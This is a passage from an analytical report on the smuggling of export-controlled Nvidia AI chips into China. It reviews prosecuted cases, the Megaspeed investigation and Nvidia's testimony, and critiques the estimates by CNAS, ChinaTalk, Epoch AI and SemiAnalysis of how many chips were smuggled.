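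Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators.

The Hao Global case involves much less money, but its facts are better established. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI puts the number of chips that reached China at 1,776. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, those chips would be worth $53 million to $62 million, well under half of the $160 million. That is close to the roughly $50 million that Hsu and his company received from China by wire transfer.

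Prosecutors have charged two other men in the same investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, "SANDKYAN", in American warehouses and declared the chips as generic computer parts. Hsu's plea doesn't establish these allegations.

The Florida case is much smaller. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that four people used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never sold any property, to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments with a total of 400 A100s allegedly got through between October 2024 and January 2025. That is about 126 H100e, or roughly 16 eight-chip H100 servers. Police stopped a third and a fourth shipment, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines with H100s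 and 50 separate H200s.

If each of those ten machines held eight chips, police stopped about 130 H100e of computing capacity, roughly half of what the group tried to send. That share overstates the chance that the authorities seize any given server, because a group that police are already investigating is much more likely to lose a shipment than one they have never heard of.

The most recent arrest, on 1 October 2026, was of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. He allegedly told chip suppliers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, and used freight companies to send them on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them leaving for Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say an associate of Lui's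 emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had gone to China.

This evidence is unusually specific, but it covers under 3% of the alleged $300 million. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the indictment also cites more than $176 million that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade between January and October 2024. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) said Lui allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government. If prosecutors can prove that, it will matter more than the dollar total, because keeping advanced chips from the Chinese state is closer to the original purpose of the controls than keeping them from start-ups.

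### Getting an order approved

The cases suggest that difficulty obtaining servers can limit smuggling. Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English allegedly had a buyer in China, forged certificates and sham customers in Thailand, but no servers. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports from court records that English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. A company's compliance checks stopped the deal. The group then tried to order 500 more, but that deal also failed.

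In the Supermicro case, two of the accused worked for Supermicro. Prosecutors say they told Company-1 what to order and helped prepare the false records that led Supermicro's compliance staff to approve the sales. This fits the theory that access to servers is the bottleneck and that much of the profit goes to people who can get an order approved. The evidence comes from only two cases, though, and smugglers whose orders went through without inside help may not have been caught.

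Compliance staff can also check a server after delivery. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants prepared for this by putting thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the real servers. Some of the replicas were in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera filmed the broker and another man allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial numbers so that they could move them between boxes and replicas.

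An inspector who counts boxes, or even serial numbers, may be counting fake servers. Turning them on would be a more reliable check, but that is impossible if the owner says the servers are still waiting to be installed, which is often true.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most prominent suspected chip diverter that prosecutors have not charged. Founded in 2023, it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Using customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, according to Thairath. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

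The difference is about 50,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that most of them were B200s, which would make their total capacity about 111,000 H100e, more than sixty times that of the H100s that Hao Global is believed to have got into China. But the gap doesn't show that any chips went to China, because some may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia hadn't visited, and others may have arrived after the inspections. Epoch AI therefore allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were smuggled. The true number missing could also be higher, if the customs data are incomplete or the inspectors counted fake equipment. Epoch AI thinks Megaspeed is a different company from the Company-1 linked to the dummy servers.

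Senators Wyden and Warren put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly $12 billion in their letter, but the customs data, which cover a longer period, show only $4.6 billion arriving in Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed may have sent the rest to other countries, the customs database may have missed many shipments, or the senators' figure may include orders that Nvidia's partners never delivered. Until someone reconciles the two figures, 50,000 is a poor estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for.

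The official investigation has been slow. Commerce opened it in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side, but the joint statement of 16 November 2026 announced no charges. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Indonesian police reportedly found empty server racks when they raided one of Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The racks could have been empty because somebody had removed the servers or because nobody had yet installed any.

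On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by US export controls now needs a licence, and Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the department will refuse applications by default. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US security or foreign-policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), not proof that any chips reached China.

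Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the listed companies, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

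Megaspeed could have broken the rules without smuggling anything, because the licence requirement also covers Chinese-owned companies outside China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of Megaspeed owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Alibaba, so a Chinese developer may have used many of the chips that Nvidia did find. Most lawyers thought such rentals were legal at the time.

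### What Nvidia now concedes

Nvidia insisted for years that there was no black market for its products, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that its largest Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules.

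Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying when he said there was no evidence of smuggling and when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Whether or not his statements were honest, they now have no value as evidence that smuggling was rare.

His concession is believable, because Nvidia had good commercial reasons to keep denying the problem. But he made it after a co-founder of one of Nvidia's main server makers was indicted, and he gave no figure for how many chips were involved. Blaming distant customers is also the least harmful explanation for Nvidia, although it fits the charges made so far.

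Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. But he testified that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, and that Nvidia got the impression it wasn't supposed to look in every box. Nvidia then put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and says it is still investigating.

The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia about possible smuggling, but investigators don't regard the company as a target, according to a source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia has begun requiring customers to run software that tracks its chips. If the software works, it could eventually provide better evidence than any inspection, but it can't show where chips went in 2024 and 2025.

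### Chinese tenders and trade records

Buying a smuggled chip does not break Chinese law, so public institutions in China sometimes name the chips they want in published documents. For a New York Times investigation in August 2024, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that contain them. It identified 12 state-affiliated organizations that had bought such chips since the controls began. Some were already on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization, and others were large universities or research laboratories. It also found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing.

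In September 2026 C4ADS published a follow-up, which used records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Little-known companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Trade data for 2023 to 2025 also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

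These numbers are very small. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, and the 50 shipments over three years are worth less than 3% of what the Supermicro defendants allegedly sent in a few weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its total would exclude a tender for "a high-performance server" or a shipment declared as computer parts.

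Procurement records also overrepresent state buyers of smuggled chips. Universities and state laboratories publish tenders, but private companies such as ByteDance don't have to. A study of tenders will therefore find mostly state buyers even if private companies buy nearly all the chips. Some of the chips in the tenders may also have entered China lawfully before the controls. The records do establish that organizations with military ties have obtained restricted chips, which American officials said they wanted to prevent.

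Estimates based on planning documents can be much larger. In July 2025 Bloomberg reporters reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would use more than 115,000 restricted H100s and H200s. About 70% of the capacity was planned for one site in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. But a developer can name a chip in a planning application without knowing where to get it. Nvidia made a similar point, and people familiar with US investigations and the black market doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000 chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

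Those doubts look weaker now. If most of the servers that Company-1 bought went to China, a single network moved more than 40,000 chips there in about two years. That still doesn't show that any of the chips went to Xinjiang.

### A Blackwell rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters found more direct evidence in loan documents. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from a Shanghai bank and offered computing equipment as collateral. The reporters took one item's serial number from the filings and entered it in a public warranty database. The database listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and gave a model name that matched a GB300 NVL72, one of the systems that Huang had called too big to smuggle. The rack is two metres tall, holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

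*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes further loans secured by restricted hardware. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with Blackwell chips and 32 servers with H200s at the same data centre. A third company pledged Supermicro and Dell servers with older chips, and it is unclear whether those had American approval. The Blackwell equipment is better evidence of smuggling, because sending it to China has always required a licence, which US policy is to refuse.

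Some of the equipment may have arrived under a false description. A customs record shows that in May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis", the metal housings for storage servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a housing but a normal price for a server with H100s or H200s. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 units.

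The serial number makes this evidence more convincing than a dealer's claim to have a server in stock. A borrower could pledge a machine it doesn't own, but a bank lending millions of dollars has reason to check. But Gigabyte wouldn't say who originally bought the rack, so nobody outside the trade knows who diverted it or where.

In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the Shanghai project to illustrate its largest data centre, without naming the country. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and has an ordinary commercial relationship with the company. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted any hardware there.

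According to local media, the data centre is designed for up to 800,000 servers, but the loan documents cover only the equipment that borrowers used as collateral. They show that at least one rack and dozens of servers reached Shanghai, and that lenders with government ties accepted restricted chips as security. Any other servers at the site could be smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made.

### Why more cases need not mean more smuggling

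American prosecutors have announced more cases in 2025 and 2026 than in the first years of the controls. Smuggling may have grown, but the government is also looking harder for it. Suppose smugglers deliver 100,000 chips in one year and the authorities eventually discover 10% of them. The next year smugglers deliver 60,000, but the authorities discover 30%. The number of chips in known cases would rise from 10,000 to 18,000, even though smuggling had fallen by 40%.

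Enforcement has grown. Gerut reports that Congress gave BIS another $44 million to combat illegal technology exports, and that the administration has asked for enough staff in fiscal 2027 to double the export-control workforce. The Commerce Department says its penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure is a poor measure of chip smuggling because it covers every kind of export case. Of the nearly $420 million in China-related semiconductor penalties that BIS announced in the year to May 2026, about $347 million came from Applied Materials and Cadence, whose cases involved chipmaking equipment and chip-design technology.

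Court cases also lag behind the smuggling. Prosecutors charged Lui in September 2026 over shipments in 2023 and 2024, and David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said most such investigations take years. The arrests of 2026 therefore show little about smuggling that year, when prices in China were rising fastest, and a lack of recent cases would not mean that smuggling had stopped.

The smugglers who get caught are unlikely to be typical. American prosecutors can most easily charge people who live in the United States, ship goods from there or use American banks, and nearly all the defendants in the six cases did at least one of these. Prosecutors can get much less evidence about a Malaysian company that buys servers built in Taiwan and sends them to Shenzhen. Other governments may catch some of these smugglers. For example, Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports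 of B300s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Careless people are also easier to convict. Kelly and his partners allegedly coordinated their orders in a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership".

But large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, because a company that buys billions of dollars of servers attracts attention. Once investigators find such a scheme, they also find earlier shipments in its records. The known cases could therefore include most of the smuggled chips even if most smugglers escape detection. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. The same cases imply a total eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

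Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The Supermicro figure comes from an indictment that Liaw is contesting, and the Megaspeed figure comes from a gap between two tallies of its hardware. If a jury acquits the Supermicro defendants and Megaspeed shows that its missing servers were not diverted, more than four-fifths of the chips would come off the list.

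## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

The known cases cover only detected smuggling, so any estimate of the total has to include a guess at the rest. Three groups of researchers have produced estimates, with central figures ranging from about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone to 660,000 H100e for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. The narrowest of their ranges runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Chinese tenders and shipping records that C4ADS searched list restricted chips worth about $15 million, enough for roughly 500 H100s. The rest of each total comes from indictments, journalism and assumptions.

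### From hundreds of chips to 140,000

In October 2023, a year after the first controls, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist thought that few banned chips were reaching China. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), gives their best guess for that year as "likely in the hundreds, but plausibly in the low thousands". They expected organised smugglers to bring in many more, and saw a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

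They also proposed a way to measure smuggling. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and ask owners to produce a random selection of them. Suppose owners abroad are registered as holding 1 million chips, and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them. Each inspection has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that 229 inspections find nothing missing is 0.99^229, or about 10%. If 229 inspections did find nothing missing, BIS could be 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 chips had been smuggled. Smugglers could defeat the check by swapping serial numbers, but it would need far less guesswork than any estimate made since. BIS had no such register, and Grunewald and Fist were still asking for a reporting requirement in 2025.

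Reporters had found dealers in China selling banned chips by the hundred before Grunewald and Fist (2025) published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 17,000 to 770,000. The central estimate was eleven times the figure to which they had earlier given even odds.

These numbers come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each unknown from a range the researchers consider plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The 90% range contains the middle 90% of those totals. It depends on the ranges the researchers chose, so the true number could easily lie outside it if they chose badly.

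Most of the 140,000 estimate comes from a model of sales by small dealers. The Wall Street Journal had counted about 70 dealers, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese shopping sites. Their model assumes that there were between 38 and 150, each selling an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month, which gives 118,000 chips a year. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 chips a year and the high ends give 1.8 million.

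The estimate depends much more on sales per dealer than on the number of dealers. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, dealers sold an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the range they used. At that rate, 75 dealers would have sold only 15,000 chips. They set the range higher because reporters had heard of single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have avoided reporters. They concede that large orders are also the ones reporters are most likely to hear about. Whether the estimate is nearer 15,000 or 140,000 depends on a judgement about how common such orders were.

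Their model also includes a route in which cloud companies in Asia act as fronts. Between one and ten of these companies would each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips and divert 40% to 99% of them. Grunewald and Fist saw only a 20% chance that this was happening alongside the dealers' trade in 2024, and a 75% chance that the dealers' trade was the only major route. They left the remaining 5% for the possibility that their whole approach was wrong. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, large front companies mattered more than Grunewald and Fist expected. But they also warn that they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

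As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist counted 132 online listings for H100s and H200s. Among sellers who gave their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those selling single cards had about 400. If these averages held for all 57 server listings and 75 card listings, the total stock would be about 98,000 chips. Many offers in this market are duplicates or fakes, so the match with the model is weaker evidence than it looks. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and likely unreliable.

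### ChinaTalk's figure for 2025

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extends the estimate to 2025. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter, kept the estimate of 140,000 H100e for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000. The total for the two years is 452,000 H100e.

Epoch AI dates Zakaria's estimate to April 2025, but the year must be 2026, because he discusses the charges against Supermicro's employees, which prosecutors announced in March 2026. He was writing within weeks of Epoch AI and had seen much of the same news. His estimate would deserve some credit as a forecast if he had made it in early 2025 and later research had confirmed it.

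The Supermicro charges alone raised his median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. He warns that every new piece of data can change it wildly.

Zakaria's total for 2024 is probably too high even if 140,000 chips is the right count, because he counted each chip as one H100e. About a third of the chips in Grunewald and Fist's model are A100s, which have less than a third of the H100's capacity, and Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100e. Zakaria got his overall range, 193,500 to 1.345 million, by adding the low ends for the two years and adding the high ends. This range is too wide if the errors in the two years are unrelated, since both would rarely be extreme at once, but about right if the same mistake affects both years.

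### Epoch AI's diversion model

Epoch AI's estimate, published on 29 April 2026, puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 466,000 chips. Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote it, built one model of chips leaving lawful trade abroad and another of dealers selling them in China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two models should give about the same total.

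The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed. Juniewicz then discounts the doubtful cases, assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, reached China. She applies a further discount by assuming that about 80% of what prosecutors and reporters allege is accurate, with a range of 61% to 94%. Finally, she divides the result by a detection rate, the fraction of all smuggled computing capacity that has come to light.

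A simplified calculation, using the middle of each range, shows how much the estimate depends on that last step. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 191,000. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
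| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

The full model's median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the simplified version produces nearly the same range, so uncertainty about which allegations are true adds little to its width.

Epoch AI bases its middle value for the detection rate, 25%, on estimates for other crimes, which are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Juniewicz considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives two different upper limits for the rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote. The low end of the total is 191,000 H100e with the 80% limit and 255,000 with the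 60% limit, but the median barely changes.

Dividing by a fixed detection rate also magnifies the effect of each doubtful case on the total. At a rate of 25%, the simplified total is about 434,000 H100e if no Megaspeed chips reached China and 790,000 if all 50,000 did. The 356,000 H100e difference is more than three times the capacity of the missing chips, because the formula adds three undetected chips for every detected one.

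A newly announced case raises the total in the same way, unless the researchers also raise the detection rate to reflect better enforcement. Anyone updating the April estimate will have to decide whether to raise that rate when they add the October 2026 arrest of Earthmade's owner over shipments from 2023 and 2024.

### Epoch AI's resale model

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Juniewicz took the ranges for both numbers from Grunewald and Fist. For 2025, she widened the range for dealers to between 20 and 200 because fewer reporters had counted them and she couldn't tell whether the market had grown or shrunk.

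She also allowed for much larger dealers during the months in 2025 when the United States blocked the H20. The Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. For those months, she raised the top of the range for a dealer's sales from 12,000 chips a year to an annual rate of 40,000, which only one dealer in a hundred would exceed in her model.

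Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a vendor, so Epoch AI scales up its estimate of vendor sales to include them. It assumes that vendors handle between 57% and 96% of smuggled chips, with a median of 82%. Using the middle values for 2024, 75 vendors selling 118,000 chips would imply about 144,000 smuggled chips in total. The high share for vendors seems plausible because resale is legal in China and every known case of diversion involved middlemen. But a company that smuggles chips for itself has no need to advertise, so reporters and researchers probably wouldn't know about it.

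Juniewicz's model assumes that dealers' sales are partly correlated. Each simulated dealer's sales vary individually, but a shared shock, such as a crackdown in Hong Kong, also affects them all. If sales were independent, good and bad years would cancel out across 75 dealers and the estimated range would be far too narrow. Using a single random draw for the whole market would make the range too wide.

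The resale model gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is higher than the diversion model's because the resale model multiplies two very uncertain numbers, and in some runs both are high.

### Why averaging the models raises the median

To combine the models, Epoch AI repeatedly took a random result from each and averaged the two, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median was 660,000, which is closer to the other model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, despite the weighting. This happened because smuggling can't fall below zero, while a few simulated totals run into the millions. A very high result from either model therefore raises the average much more than a very low one lowers it.

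Suppose each of the two models gives 300,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 with equal probability, so both have a median of 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of results, and their averages are 300,000, 400,000 (twice), 500,000, 650,000 (twice), 750,000 (twice) and 1,000,000. The median of these averages is 650,000, which is higher than either model's median.

Averaging the two models' results also narrows the range, because the average is extreme only when both results are. When researchers don't know which model is right, it makes more sense to pick one model's result at random each time. If each model's results follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for lopsided data, an average that gives the diversion model 60% of the weight closely reproduces Epoch AI's published figures. Picking at random with the same weights gives a median of about 600,000 H100e and a 90% range of roughly 200,000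 to 1.9 million. The published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore too narrow even on Epoch AI's own assumptions, though the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

The two models have similar medians, but they use some of the same evidence, so the agreement does less to confirm either one. Five smugglers appear in both lists of cases. They account for only about 9,000 chips, but their orders also helped researchers decide how much a dealer might sell. Gate of the Era sold many Supermicro servers in 2025, so some may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Juniewicz also chose the ranges for both models, and had no hard data for the detection rate or the number of dealers in 2025.

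The same problem affects comparisons between the three groups. Zakaria used Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 unchanged. Juniewicz used Grunewald and Fist's number of dealers and sales per dealer, and thanks them and Zakaria for feedback. All the estimates draw on a few investigations by the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times. If reporters misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

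ChinaTalk provides a more independent check on China's total computing capacity. Zakaria added up every source of chips, including rented ones, and got about 2.8 million H100e. His colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. This supports the total but not the estimates of how much came from each source, because the total would be the same if smugglers had supplied 300,000 H100e fewer and foreign data centres 300,000 more.

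Customs data are the best separate evidence on smuggling itself. Juniewicz compared trade records for 2024 and 2025 in an analysis that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling should produce a gap in this direction. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e if the mix of chips was similar.

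That would be about a quarter of Epoch AI's total, from one route, and it doesn't depend on guesses about dealers or detection rates. Customs gaps can also have innocent causes, so it isn't proof. But if even half of the gap was smuggled AI chips, the estimate based on dealers' average reported sales, in the low tens of thousands, must be too low for the two years together.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

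The estimates also give very different shares of China's computing power, mainly because they divide by different things.

| Estimate | Smuggled chips | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | About 140,000 chips in 2024 | Training capacity China acquired in 2024 | 10% (range 1% to 40%) |
| Grunewald and Fist | The same chips | Capacity for running models acquired in 2024 | 6% (range 1% to 30%) |
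| ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e through 2025 | All capacity, including rented chips abroad: 2.8m H100e | 16% |
| ChinaTalk | The same chips | Chips inside China: 1.8m H100e | 25% |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100e through 2025 | Chips inside China: about 1.9m H100e | About a third |

Grunewald and Fist counted only the chips China acquired in one year from smugglers, Nvidia's lawful H20 sales and Huawei. They estimated the smuggled share of computing capacity separately for training and running models, because the H20 is much better at running models than at training them. They assumed that developers can use 80% of an H20's processing capacity when running a model, but only 12% of an H100's, because the H100 spends most of its time waiting for its memory. On those assumptions, the two chips are about equally useful for running models, but an H20 is worth only about a fifth of an H100 for training.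 China bought about a million H20s in 2024, so smuggled chips made up a smaller share of its capacity for running models than for training them. The H100e totals in the other estimates don't account for this difference, so they somewhat overstate the importance of smuggled chips for running models.

Their count of Huawei chips may also be too high. They assumed that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made enough components for Huawei to assemble between 750,000 and 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips, and added those that a Chinese factory had made. Zakaria later counted 650,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the weaker 910B, over a longer period. If the total included fewer Huawei chips, the smuggled share for 2024 would be higher than 10%.

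Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share is larger partly because it estimates more smuggling and partly because it leaves out rented chips. Including the 1.03 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China rents abroad would lower the share from about a third to 23%. Across Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up between about a fifth and well over half of the computing power inside China.

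Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* provides widely used figures for Chinese computing capacity, but they exclude smuggled chips, so readers can easily overstate the smuggled share. Dividing the 660,000 smuggled H100e by the roughly 1.2 million that China bought lawfully or made itself gives 55%, which is the ratio of smuggled chips to all others, not their share of the total.

These percentages are shares of the computing power China obtained, not of the purchases that the controls prevented, so none of them is the displacement share.

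### The rise from 2024 to 2025

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing capacity tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Capacity grew faster because smugglers were moving better chips. Blackwells made up about half of the total in 2025, and the average smuggled chip had almost twice the capacity of the average one in 2024.

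Smuggling likely rose from 2024 to 2025, but this is not certain because the estimates for the two years overlap a great deal. The 90% range is 64,000 to 419,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 189,000 to 1.29 million for 2025.

American restrictions probably caused some of the smuggling. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring a licence in April 2025. Losing such a large supply gave buyers a reason to look elsewhere, and the Financial Times found that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of chips over the next three months.

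But smuggling could also have grown that year for other reasons. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity, and because the controls already covered them, they would have attracted smugglers even if the H20 had remained on sale. Chinese developers also wanted more computing power as their models became popular. To isolate the effect of the H20 restriction, researchers would need to know how much smuggling would have grown without it. The end of the restriction might have helped them estimate this, but Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again, and Epoch AI couldn't establish whether grey-market sales recovered.

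Part of the pattern in Juniewicz's estimates comes from her assumptions. She raised the limit on dealers' sales for the months of the H20 ban because of the Financial Times report, so the simulated surge in those months is partly an assumption. Nobody observed the steady rise in her quarterly figures for 2024, which comes from dividing the annual total in line with Nvidia's H100 production three months earlier.

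### Figures that extend into 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable model for 2026. The nearest thing is an assumption by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank where Fist has also worked. It assumes smugglers will take 4% of the chips American companies planned to produce in 2026, or about 276,000, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That is almost exactly Epoch AI's number for 2025, so it in effect assumes no change from that year. The assumption predates the remote-access rule and most of the rise in grey-market prices. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had treated about 4% of world production as the most smugglers could hope to get in 2025.

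A much larger estimate appeared in November 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Gigawatts measure electricity use, and SemiAnalysis did not disclose how many chips this represents or how it converted chips into gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's count of up to 1.5 million chips assumes that the figure covers only the chips' own power, but servers also need power for processors, networking and fans. Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at up to 10.2 kilowatts with H200s and about 14.3 kilowatts with B200s, so counting whole servers gives far fewer chips.

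| What 1.5 gigawatts would mean | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All H200s, power of the chips only | 2.1m | 2.1m |
| All B200s, power of the chips only | 1.5m | 3.4m |
| All H200s, power of whole servers | 1.2m | 1.2m |
| All B200s, power of whole servers | 0.8m | 1.9m |

Only the third of these totals falls within Epoch AI's 90% range. The two estimates may cover different periods, since SemiAnalysis could have included most of 2026. SemiAnalysis also says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. Outsiders can't check SemiAnalysis's estimate because it comes without a chip count or a method, but it is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's range seriously.

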